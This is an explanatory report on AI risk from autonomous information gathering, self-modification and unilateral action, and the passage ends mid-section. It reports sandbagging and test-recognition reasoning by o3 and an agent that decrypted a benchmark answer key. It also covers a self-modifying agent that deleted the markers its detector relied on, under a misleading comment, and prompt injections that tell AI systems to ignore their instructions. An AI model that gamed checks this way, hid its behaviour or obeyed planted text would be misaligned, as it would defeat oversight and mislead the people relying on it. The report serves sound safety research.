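# Autonomous information gathering, self-modification and unilateral action as a combined threat from advanced AI

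## The claim and where it comes from

One line of thought about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) focuses on what a system can do in the world and what its owners let it do, whereas much other writing treats intelligence itself as the source of danger. On this view, four properties matter, especially when one system has all of them: it gathers its own information, changes itself, acts on other computer systems with no person in between, and competes with people for resources both can use.

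Put simply, the claim is that a very capable system that only answers questions may be less dangerous than a less capable one that has all four properties. For example, one program might outdo any living chemist but run on a computer with no network connection, keep no memory from one question to the next and stop once it has printed its answer. It could do harm only through the person who reads the answer. A middling program might look up whatever it needs, rewrite its own instructions, log in to other machines and use up server time that its owners wanted for something else. It would probably make more mistakes than the chemistry program, and those mistakes would take effect without a person having to act on them.

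The comparison leaves out deliberate misuse. A poisoner with access to the chemistry program is a serious problem, but the claim concerns harm that starts with the system rather than its user.

### The terms

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, how, and under what conditions. A bank's threat model for its cash machines might list a thief, a copied card, and a machine that doesn't check the card's chip. In the threat model this report covers, the AI system is what could cause harm.

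Raw intelligence means the ability to solve problems, considered apart from goals, permissions and connections to the world. A chess engine on an offline laptop has a great deal of it in one narrow field and very little else. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. An agent asked for a cheap flight may book one, whereas a chatbot would only give advice. Most current agents consist of a neural network and a scaffold, which is ordinary software that supplies the network with tools, memory and instructions. The network's weights, which are numbers fixed by training, determine how it responds.

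A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. This can happen without malice. For example, engineers at a video site who want to please viewers may tune their recommendation program to lengthen viewing time, and end up with a program that promotes videos that make people too angry to stop watching.

In autonomous information gathering, a system chooses and obtains its own data without a person selecting or checking it first. Search engines have relied on a simple version for decades, using crawlers that follow links from page to page without an employee picking the pages.

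Self-modification occurs when a system changes what determines its later behaviour, which can be its stored notes, tools, code, weights or successor. It ranges from mild cases, such as a phone keyboard adding its owner's slang to its dictionary, to the extreme of recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the system better at producing the next. Some researchers would not call cases as mild as the keyboard self-modification.

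A system's interaction with other computer systems is unmediated when no person approves or sees it before it takes effect, as when a trading program sends orders straight to a stock exchange. Unilateral action goes further, because the system acts on its own decision without the consent of the people responsible for it. The trading program's orders are not unilateral, because the firm chose the strategy and agreed to automatic orders. If the program opened an account with another broker without the firm's agreement, it would also be acting unilaterally.

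An AI system competes with humans when its gain in resources, control or work is their loss. For example, a bot that buys concert tickets competes with the people trying to buy them.

Crawlers, keyboards, trading programs and ticket bots have been around for years, and none of them is frightening. That is a fair objection to any view that treats one of the properties as dangerous by itself. The claim holds only if the properties are complementary, meaning that each adds more danger when the others are present than it does alone. If their dangers merely add up, the combination deserves no special attention, and engineers can deal with each property separately.

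### Good, Omohundro and Sotala

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965, is a well-known starting point for the idea of a machine that improves itself. Its author, I. J. Good, was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

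In Good's argument, self-modification follows from intelligence. He is an awkward source for the four-part claim because he contributed both one of its properties and the rival view that enough intelligence produces the rest.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, began *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers take special care, he argued, the robot will resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It need not be hostile to people. More computing power helps it win chess games, as it helps with almost any other goal, so acquiring that power becomes an instrumental goal. Omohundro's account includes self-modification, action on other computers and competition with people, but he presented them as things a goal-seeking system will tend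 to do rather than properties that a designer adds or leaves out.

The argument has had critics from early on. Alexander Kruel, a blogger whose interviews with AI researchers are discussed below, thought it circular, because anyone who assumes a system that pushes every goal to its logical extreme has already assumed the danger. A reader of those interviews complained that Omohundro gave no quantities, in particular no rate at which the system discounts the future. The complaint is reasonable, since a robot that cares mostly about the next game has little reason to spend years collecting computers.

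In *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (2010), the Finnish researcher Kaj Sotala considered how an AI might go from being harmless to having real power, looking at advantages a digital mind could have over people besides better reasoning. Extra hardware makes it faster. Copies multiply its labour, and they start with everything the original has learned. J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist and author, made much the same point to Kruel when he suggested making 20,000 copies of an AI and organising them like Google or Apple. No copy would have to be cleverer than an ordinary employee.

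### Kruel's interviews

Kruel wrote to AI researchers under his own name and posted their answers as XiXiDu on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI. In *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, Gyrodiot (2020) dates the series to 2011 to 2013 and reproduces the e-mail, in which Kruel explained that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic ties and was conducting an informal interview.

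*Interview series on risks from AI*, the index of the series, lists thirty-six names. They include Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI as a discipline; Pat Hayes, known for his work on representing knowledge in logic; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. A few come from other fields, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman. The respondents often gave Watson, IBM's program for the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, as their example of an impressive machine. One of them, Michael Dyer, said Watson could not read a child's story and explain what the characters wanted.

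In an early question, Kruel asked respondents for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI", which he defined as "AGI capable of self-modification that is not provably non-dangerous". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system competent across most kinds of mental work. In another question, he told respondents to assume an internet connection and asked how likely a human-level system was to modify itself up to massively superhuman intelligence within hours, days or five years. His definition therefore included one of the four properties, self-modification, and the other question included an internet connection, which is a precondition for two more. Neither question included competition with people. Because Kruel did not ask about the four-part claim itself, his respondents' answers should not be counted for or against it.

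The definition drew objections at once. Abram Demski, then a doctoral student, said that AIs matching it arguably existed already and had done little harm. Others objected to "provably". Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, asked what would have happened if someone had told the Wright brothers to prove aeroplanes safe before building one. Kevin Korb, of Monash University, said that the probability of humans eventually going extinct is 1, and Kruel then added "within 100 years" to the question. On the discussion page of *Interview series on risks from AI*, Kruel recalled that he had twice asked LessWrong readers for help with the wording and had changed the questions both times. The later version dropped the phrase "badly done" but kept both conditions that defined it.

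Most respondents who estimated the probability of extinction gave a low figure. The table shows some of these estimates alongside the same respondents' answers about rapid self-improvement.

| Respondent | Extinction | Rapid rise far above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | Zero | Zero |
| Monica Anderson | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Michael Littman | "Epsilon" | Essentially zero within days, 1% within five years |
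| Paul Cohen | Near zero | Days, weeks or months, once a machine understands what it reads |
| Nils Nilsson | 0.01% this century | 5% within hours, 50% within days, 90% within five years |
| Tim Finin | 0.001 | 0.0001 within hours or days, 0.01 within five years |
| Brandon Rohrer | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Peter Gacs | Near 1% | Rejected the scenario |
| Donald Loveland | "Ultimately 95%" | No figure |

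Loveland's 95% looks like an outlier because he was estimating the chance that artificial minds would replace people in the long run, as a kind of evolution. He thought humanity was safe from a takeover this century. The same ambiguity appears in a LessWrong discussion, *All existential risks are of such vastly low probability*, where commenters argue over two estimates. One is below 10^-20, for involuntary extinction without replacement through one type of badly done AGI. The other is above 90%, for voluntary replacement given any AGI at all. A commenter reasonably called the tiny figure overconfident, but much of the gap between the estimates depends on whether a species that chooses to become something else counts as extinct.

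Nilsson's row bears most directly on the question of intelligence and danger. He gave a human-level machine a 50% chance of far surpassing human intelligence within days and a 90% chance within five years, but put the chance of extinction this century at one in ten thousand. Cohen also considered a rapid rise more likely than extinction. Hector Levesque called the chance of a rapid rise "good" and the chance of extinction "low". Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of self-improving programs, told Kruel in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* that the chance of such a rise was high "for the next few decades" and the chance of extinction was low "for the next few months".

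The reasons these four gave do not show that they saw little danger in intelligence as such. Cohen thought human-level reasoning was far out of reach, which is a reason for calm whatever such a machine might do. Schmidhuber's few months are hardly a forecast at all. Kruel wanted the probability of extinction *given* that someone builds the dangerous kind of AI, but several respondents seem to have given him the overall probability, which takes into account the chance that nobody builds it. A person can put the overall probability at one in a thousand and still think the machine would be very dangerous once built.

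The series is a weak measure of expert opinion because Kruel had no sampling rule. He wrote to well-known researchers, people he found by keyword search and people readers suggested, many hundreds in all by his own account. At the time of the Schmidhuber interview, most had not answered, and some who had answered asked him not to publish their replies. Researchers may ignore such an e-mail because they find the subject silly or because they find it too serious for a quick reply, so nobody can tell which way the missing replies bias the result. The reinforcement-learning researcher Michael Littman had once polled his Princeton colleagues in a similar way. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, he remarked that the survey was a better guide to researchers' state of mind than to the reality of their predictions.

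The series is better evidence of how people reasoned. It records established researchers explaining in their own words what they found plausible or absurd, at a time when few of them had reason to take a public position.

### A list without an author

Those reasons contain most of the four-part claim, in scattered form. No single author can take the credit for the list.

Several respondents already held that a machine which only answers questions is fairly safe. Hayes compared a superintelligent question-answering system to an unworldly scholar who wants to be left alone to think, and saw no danger in it. A LessWrong reader objected that more resources allow more thinking, so even this scholar might have a use for other people's computers. John Tromp, a computer scientist who works on board games, said the importance of the risk depends on how much control people give computers over industry,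 medicine and infrastructure. He saw little to fear as long as machines only assist the humans in charge.

Laurent Orseau, who studied self-modifying agents, came close to making this claim. He thought there was a "non-negligible possibility" that an AI would gain much more power than humanity without being more intelligent. It could move at the speed of a network, restore itself from backups, send e-mail in anyone's name and talk its way into secure sites. The safest design he could think of was a question-answering system that may not ask questions of its own, but he acknowledged that such a system could not learn by itself and might never become as clever as its makers would like. On that reasoning, autonomous information gathering makes a system both more useful and harder to contain.

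Dyer drew the line at self-replication, where a system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine or, in his robot version, in another factory. He was not much worried about robots copying themselves in a factory while people controlled its energy and materials, but he was worried about robots that could build a new factory and hold on to the resources. Schmidhuber expected users to give self-improving AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones, and thought the supply of physical resources would determine which of those AIs multiplied. Eray Ozkural, a computer scientist, worried that an agent built only to learn as much as possible would seek more computers and territory to do so. Demski came closest to a full list, but his five conditions only partly overlap with the four properties.

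In the more recent *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern neural-network research, writes that AI systems could cause a catastrophe while still being worse than people at some tasks. He adds that they do not need bodies if they can manipulate people or pay them to carry out physical tasks. Capability still matters in his account, since he is describing systems more powerful than those that existed when he wrote. But such systems could arrive much sooner than ones that are better than people at everything.

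Kruel's respondents could treat all of this as speculation about machines that did not exist. In 2026, AI agents under test accessed outside computer systems without authorization, and the argument now also concerns software that companies already run.

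## Gathering information without supervision

A bakery chain might use a program to decide how much bread each shop should bake. Engineers train it on sales figures that the staff picked out, so people have chosen what it learns from. When a manager asks for the latest flour prices and the program fetches the supplier's list, a person has still decided what to look up. But if the manager only asks why one shop is selling less bread, the program might check old weather records, read a rival's website and cut the price of rye for a week to see what customers do. It is then choosing its own searches and experiments. If it also stores the results and bases later prices on them, it is learning from data it collected itself.

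An AI system gathers information autonomously in the full sense when it chooses its own searches and experiments, or when it collects or generates data and then learns from it. Training on selected data and looking things up on request do not qualify. The boundaries are not always clear in practice. Companies train language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, on far more text than anyone could read, so people select the sources and filters rather than each page. The bakery program would lose its autonomy if the manager had to approve every search beforehand, even though the program itself would be the same.

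Many current agents choose at least some of their own searches. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, describe the loop that allows this. The language model receives a request and produces an action, such as a database query. The scaffold runs the query and returns the result to the model, which uses it to produce the next action. An agent's fifth search can therefore depend on what it found in the fourth, whereas a simple web crawler follows links by a fixed rule.

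Some agents also learn from their results. Su and colleagues contrast these agents, which adapt as they work by updating a stored memory, with language models used alone, which learn nothing after release. Some developers go further and train systems on data that those systems generated, a form of self-modification.

### What gets in when nobody checks

An agent may discard figures that look absurd, as a clerk compiling a report usually would, but nobody will know whether it did unless someone checks its input. Su and colleagues give the example of a falsehood that the model made up, which enters the agent's memory as a fact and influences later tasks. An attacker can also plant false material there. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Thinker to Society* that such material can lie dormant and so get past safety filters that check only the current exchange.

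An agent that chooses what to read can also find opportunities that nobody pointed out to it. It can learn to use an unfamiliar tool by reading the documentation as it works. Companies want agents to do this because an engineer who asks an agent to fix a broken report does not want to list every file it will need. But the manual for a backup system may also explain how to delete the backups, and the engineer may never learn that the agent read that page.

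An agent might learn facts about itself, such as who runs it, whether anyone logs its actions, or whether its current task is real.

### Recognising a test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines situational awareness as a system's ability to access and use information about itself, the processes that can modify it, or the context in which it runs. This includes the ability to recognise a test, which researchers usually call evaluation awareness. Developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, but a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could still pass. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

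Some of the evidence comes from a model's chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from the testing organisation Apollo Research and the AI company OpenAI, tested OpenAI's model o3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces two passages from these tests. In one test, the researchers told the model that a high score might lead them to remove some of its knowledge. In its chain of thought, the model raised the possibility that this was a test and mentioned a scenario in which it would "purposely degrade performance to avoid detection". In another, the researchers set unrealistic tasks to see whether the model would falsely mark them as complete, and it wrote that the tasks did not make sense and might be a test. These two examples do not show how often the model reasons this way.

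Apollo Research tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, for scheming (the covert pursuit of a model's own aims). It found the model reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of runs, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These counts are a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Models that do not write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they do not clearly behave as if they were unaware of them.

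Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied whether models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed the records to a model and asked it up to five questions about each. Some questions were direct, such as whether the record was an evaluation, while others were indirect, such as whether anyone would suffer if the answer were subtly wrong. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

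The summary measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real record, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

These numbers depend a good deal on method. A set of questions that worked well for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model. The scores also depended on which model had written the real conversations, because every judge found those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike. The researchers worked out a correction for this bias. They could not check whether the models answered honestly, and their records of real use came from public collections that may not resemble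 any company's traffic. They treat the scores as an upper limit on how well a model would spot a test without prompting.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models separated test prompts from real ones in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7. The models' internal activity therefore contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but the result does not show that the models use it.

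It is less settled whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' written statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But Li and colleagues list several experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour. Both findings could be right if what a model writes about tests is a poor guide to its internal signals.

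Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) give the most sceptical assessment in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 studies of eight worrying properties and rated situational awareness "weakly implausible", the only negative rating of the eight. The best study of situational awareness, by their standards, found evidence against it. Two other studies found evidence for it but could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text. The ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, and the reviewers acknowledge that more generous scoring could change this one to "weakly plausible".

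Their review covers models up to mid-2025 and a broader ability than telling tests from real use. The later measurements are better evidence on that narrower question, and they show that current models can recognise many tests, at least when asked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats test detection as a common problem, and its priorities include tests that models cannot distinguish from real settings.

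These results are limited evidence about information gathering because in most of the experiments, the model gathered nothing. Researchers gave it a prompt or a record, and it drew a conclusion from the cues, which it could do without access to any other information.

In a case from 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, identified the test as BrowseComp, a benchmark for agents that search the web, and decrypted the answer key. This account comes from OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an incident database entry with a machine-written summary. An agent limited to documents that a person had chosen could not have looked for the key.

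The effect on the model's score was tiny. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its test results, Anthropic reported a correction after improving its check for "unintended solutions". The check flagged eleven in a version of the test that used several agents at once. Anthropic removed the leaks and ran those questions again, and eight of the eleven answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. "Unintended solutions" is a broad label, so not all eleven necessarily involved a decrypted key. The episode is evidence that an agent can find such a route by itself, but it is little help in estimating how often agents will do so.

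### Instructions planted in web pages

A language model typically receives its developer's instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) explains that many applications have no reliable way to keep the two apart. A hotel could therefore attempt a prompt injection by hiding a sentence on its website that tells AI systems to ignore their instructions and recommend the hotel. An agent comparing prices might then recommend it. The hotel does not have to break into anything, because the agent fetches the text itself.

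To find out how common such text is, Khodayari and colleagues searched for typical phrases in an archive of 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025, then checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. The true number is higher, since the search would miss disguised wording and most languages other than English.

Many of the collected instructions are closer to a "keep out" sign than to an attack. The collection contains about 15,400 instructions, including some from two other sources. Around 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to expose bots and 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation. The template that appeared on the most pages asked for random numbers. Most of the instructions are in comments, headers or text the same colour as the background, where human visitors would not see them.

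Khodayari and colleagues then measured how often models follow planted instructions. They took 100 pages, each containing a different planted instruction, and had 13 models summarise them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. When the page had been stripped down to plain text, models followed the planted instruction 3.9% of the time, and small models did so 8% of the time. In formats that preserved the page's structure, the figure was between 0.2% and 1.1%, probably because the structure shows that the instruction was in a hidden part of the page, whereas in plain text it looks like the rest of the page.

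The lowest figures make the models look slightly more resistant to planted instructions than they were. When the models received the raw response from the web server, about a quarter of runs failed, mostly because the input was too long, and these runs produced no summary in which a model could have followed the instruction. In six runs, a model noticed the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

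Summarising a page is also easier to study than a full agent with tools, and much of the text on the web is crude. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an agent built on a small open model, using malicious pages written for the study. When the page it opened contained the malicious instructions, the agent contacted the attacker's server in about 88% of runs. It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. The 88% figure is a worst case or close to it, because the model was weak and the pages were designed to trick it.

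Stronger models resist indirect prompt injections better, even when many people are trying to fool them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with prize money in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. A successful attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer. For example, an attacker might get an agent that sorts e-mail to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

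The contestants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of real-world frequency. Still, half a percent is one success in every 200 attempts, and an attacker can easily send that many e-mails. The researchers also found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance, which is some evidence that greater capability alone does not fix the problem.

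Prompt injection fits awkwardly into a threat model in which the harm starts with the AI system, because someone else wrote the hostile text. It belongs here because it weakens the owner's control over the agent, which can end up following a stranger's instructions even if the owner chose its task carefully. The harm depends on what else the agent can do, so some security rules bar agents from combining untrusted input with certain other permissions.

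### Data as a bottleneck

Gathering information can also be slow, and two of Kruel's respondents thought this would hold back even a very intelligent machine. J. Storrs Hall told him that much of science and engineering consists of experiments and data gathering, and that resources limit this work more than intelligence does. For example, testing how a new alloy behaves after a year in a furnace requires a furnace and takes a year. If the 20,000 copies of an AI that Hall imagined shared one furnace, most of them would spend their time waiting to use it.

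William Uther made a similar argument about people. Nobody has a mathematical model of human beings to load into a machine, he said, so a machine can learn to understand them only by interacting with them, which takes time and willing people. Once the machine had a good model of people, it could work out its plans without them, but he thought building the model would be a bottleneck even for an infinitely powerful machine. Uther replied "I've had an internet connection for years and I'm not super-human yet" to Kruel's question about a rapid rise, which assumed an internet connection.

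These are good arguments against sudden power through new science. They are weaker where the information already exists or can be obtained quickly. The BrowseComp answer key already existed, and an agent that tries a command on a computer often learns within a second whether it worked. Uther's "only" also looks too strong now, because language models have learned a good deal about people from text without interacting with them, though they can't learn from text how a particular manager will react to a particular request.

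The obvious reply to both men is that many copies can gather data in parallel. Uther himself suggested, not very seriously, that a machine could interact with everyone on the planet at once, which he said would collect a lot of data quickly but be tricky to organise. Willing participants are easier to find today, since large numbers of people already talk to chatbots. But a chatbot learns nothing lasting from those conversations unless it has a memory or its developer uses them for training.

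Uther added that some parts of learning about a system cannot be done in parallel. Amdahl's law, a standard calculation in computing, shows how much this limits the speedup from adding copies. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence and any number of copies can share the rest, N copies take 0.1 + 0.9/N of the time that one copy would need. Twenty copies finish about seven times as fast as one. Twenty thousand finish just under ten times as fast, and no number of copies can exceed ten times.

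How much of the work has to happen in sequence depends on what the system is trying to find out. The bakery program can watch a thousand shops at once, but it has to wait until next year to learn whether customers who complained about a price rise have come back. Searching a million web pages for an exposed password requires almost no such waiting.

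## Self-modification

If the bakery program stores what it has learned and uses it to set later prices, it has already changed itself a little. Other changes go much deeper, and as a rule, the deeper the change, the fewer systems can make it today and the less a person can learn by inspecting the result.

### From notes to goals

The shallowest change an agent can make to itself is to edit its stored notes. The bakery program might record that customers in one town rarely buy rye on Mondays. Many current agents can keep such notes, usually in ordinary language, so a manager can read, correct or delete them. Reading them all is tedious, though, and a harmful note can look sensible. The note "Customers who get refunds leave better ratings" may be true, but it could lead an agent to give refunds nobody asked for.

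An agent can also rewrite its scaffold, such as the code that looks up the weather or the standing instructions that the language model receives. Coding agents can already do this if their owners let them edit their own files. A programmer can compare the old and new code line by line and run both versions.

Changing a model's weights is a more fundamental modification, because it alters the neural network itself. Anyone with enough computing power can train an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, on data that the model wrote. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer decides whether to train it this way. A person can read the training data and test the model before and after training. But the weights are billions of numbers, and a person cannot tell by looking at them what the model will now do differently.

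To build a successor, a system would have to design and train a new model. AI companies still rely on human staff for this, although they hand a growing share of the work to AI systems. People can inspect the records of that work and test the successor, but they cannot assume it will pass the tests its predecessor passed.

The deepest change is to the system's goals. The bakery program, told by a manager to raise profits, might end up trying to open as many shops as possible. No system in the experiments described below set out to give itself new goals. Omohundro expected goal-seeking systems to avoid doing so, since a chess robot that adopted a different goal would win fewer games. But training can change what a model pursues without anyone deciding it should, and people have to infer a language model's goal from its behaviour because no line of code states it.

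These changes are ordered by how hard they are to inspect, not by how much harm they can do. For example, a few bad notes can undo a good deal of safety training.

### How a safety test goes out of date

A safety test gives people information about the AI system they tested, and each later change to that system gives them a reason to trust the result a little less. Similarly, if a garage certifies a car's brakes in March and the owner then replaces a part of them every night, the certificate means little by April.

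Suppose each change an agent makes to itself has a 1% chance of breaking some safety property, such as the refusal to write malicious software, without anyone noticing. If the changes are independent, the property survives n changes with probability 0.99^n, which is about 50% after 69 changes and 37% after 100. With a 0.1% chance per change, the probability falls to 37% after 1,000 changes, but an agent that revises its notes after every task could make that many in a few days.

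The 1% is the rate after some checking. For example, if 5% of changes break the property and a check catches four out of five of those, 1% of all changes break it undetected.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a gradual decline. If a system's compliance with safety rules falls by 1% with each generation, it will be about 40% lower after 50 generations, though no single drop is large enough to set off an alarm.

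Real changes are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 37%. It is higher if failures are concentrated in a few systems. Suppose half of all systems never break, and the other half have a 2% chance of breaking with each change. The average chance is still 1%, but 57% of systems survive 100 changes. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the abilities of self-updating agents, with most failures occurring in a few lineages. The drawback is that average performance can rise while a few agents get much worse.

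The figure is lower if one bad change makes the next more likely, for instance because an agent has deleted one of its own checks. If the chance of a break doubles to 2% after the first 50 changes, only 22% of systems get through all 100 without one. Selection can also lower the figure. When safety reduces performance and the system keeps whichever version performs best, it will tend to keep the changes that remove safety.

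Later changes can also repair earlier damage. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin et al., 2026) put 464 small programs through ten rounds of updates in simple grid worlds. The ordinary check, which measured only a program's reward and step count, let through a harmful update in 47% of runs. Safety got worse at some point in 30% of runs, equivalent to a constant risk of about 3.6% per round, but it was still worse at the end in only 8%.

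One of the grid worlds shows why the check missed so much. A program has to reach a destination without disturbing some sushi on a conveyor belt. Four updates led to the same reward in the same number of steps, but two of them made the program knock the sushi aside. No rule based only on reward and step count can distinguish these updates, however strict it is.

Duan and colleagues address this by finding a second update with the same score, running both, and having a language model compare the results. Safety then got worse in only 0.43% of runs, and all of those had recovered by the end. The gain was much smaller when they used the method to choose notes for customer-service agents, where rule violations fell from 40 to 34 in 176 conversations. Better checks can clearly slow the decay in a toy world, but there is little evidence that they do so in more realistic work.

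Checks can also misjudge ordinary performance. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, the verdict on an update at adoption matched later results on new tasks only about 56% of the time. Stricter acceptance reduced setbacks but did not make the verdicts more accurate. It may also leave an agent following a rule that no longer applies, because the agent rejected an update.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

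Schmidhuber, one of Kruel's respondents, had earlier described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. If the proof also covered safety, it would recertify the program as safe with every change. Such proofs are infeasible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

The experiment started with one coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. The agent had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studied the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system tested the new version on programming tasks and kept it if it worked and could still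 edit code.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the original agent wrote all the changes instead, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the later agents had become better at improving agents.

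The improvements were ordinary engineering. Agents learned to replace a few words in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The evolved scaffold also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used during the evolution, raising the share of SWE-bench tasks it solved from 19% with the original scaffold to 59.5%.

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the model, which sometimes made up results for software tests it had never run. They had the scaffold put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. One version of the agent earned a perfect score after only two changes by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector could then no longer identify imitated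 tool use.

A comment in the new code described this as a switch to a structured format, and a programmer skimming the change could have taken it for tidying up. This could have happened without any intention to deceive, because the system favours versions that score well and deleting the markers scored well. The change also disabled the check that would have caught later faults, which makes it a small example of the self-reinforcing case in the calculation above. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they found this kind of gaming more common when they left it visible.

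The agents could not edit the human-written procedure that determined where each one looked for its next improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor with the same lead author, made that procedure editable too. This matters most outside programming. Getting better at coding also makes an agent better at editing its own code, but getting better at writing poetry may not.

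The new system's score at predicting which research papers a conference would accept rose from 0 to 0.71, though this exaggerates the gain because the first version gave its answers in the wrong format. Its score at designing the reward signal used to train a simulated four-legged robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37.

The researchers tested whether the improvement procedure had itself improved by applying it to a new task, building agents that grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. After 50 rounds, agents built by the evolved procedure scored 0.63, while those built by the original procedure scored 0. In runs of 200 rounds that allowed further self-modification, systems that started with the evolved procedure reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evolved procedure therefore gave a head start but no clear advantage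 in the longer runs. *Hyperagents* does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

The language model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which agent to modify next stayed fixed. The researchers kept the agents in isolated containers without general internet access and published the logs. They have also begun to let the system edit the selection rule.

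*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores agents by how well their descendants perform. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task, which leaves no natural pause to test the new version.

### Models that write their own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, let models direct changes to their own weights. A model read a passage and wrote down what followed from it. The researchers trained the model on these statements and then asked it questions about the passage without showing it again. They reinforced the statements that had led to the best answers, so the model gradually learned to write more useful ones. Its accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47%, and training on its own statements worked better than training on statements written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

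In a second experiment, a small model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, for example by rotating the examples or changing the learning rate. After it practised making these choices, 72.5% of its attempts led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before practice and 0% without any training. The researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, which they picked because a model of this size could solve them with the right settings.

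The models had much less freedom than the term "self-adapting" suggests. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model could in principle change itself with any code, but these models chose only their training data and some settings. People had fixed how those choices became new weights. This restriction leaves a readable record of what the models trained on.

### Safety lost along the way

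A readable record of an AI's self-modification may not be enough to show whether the AI has become less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested before and after training on self-generated data became less safe, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. They tested two smaller models every ten steps over 200 steps of training and found that safety declined gradually.

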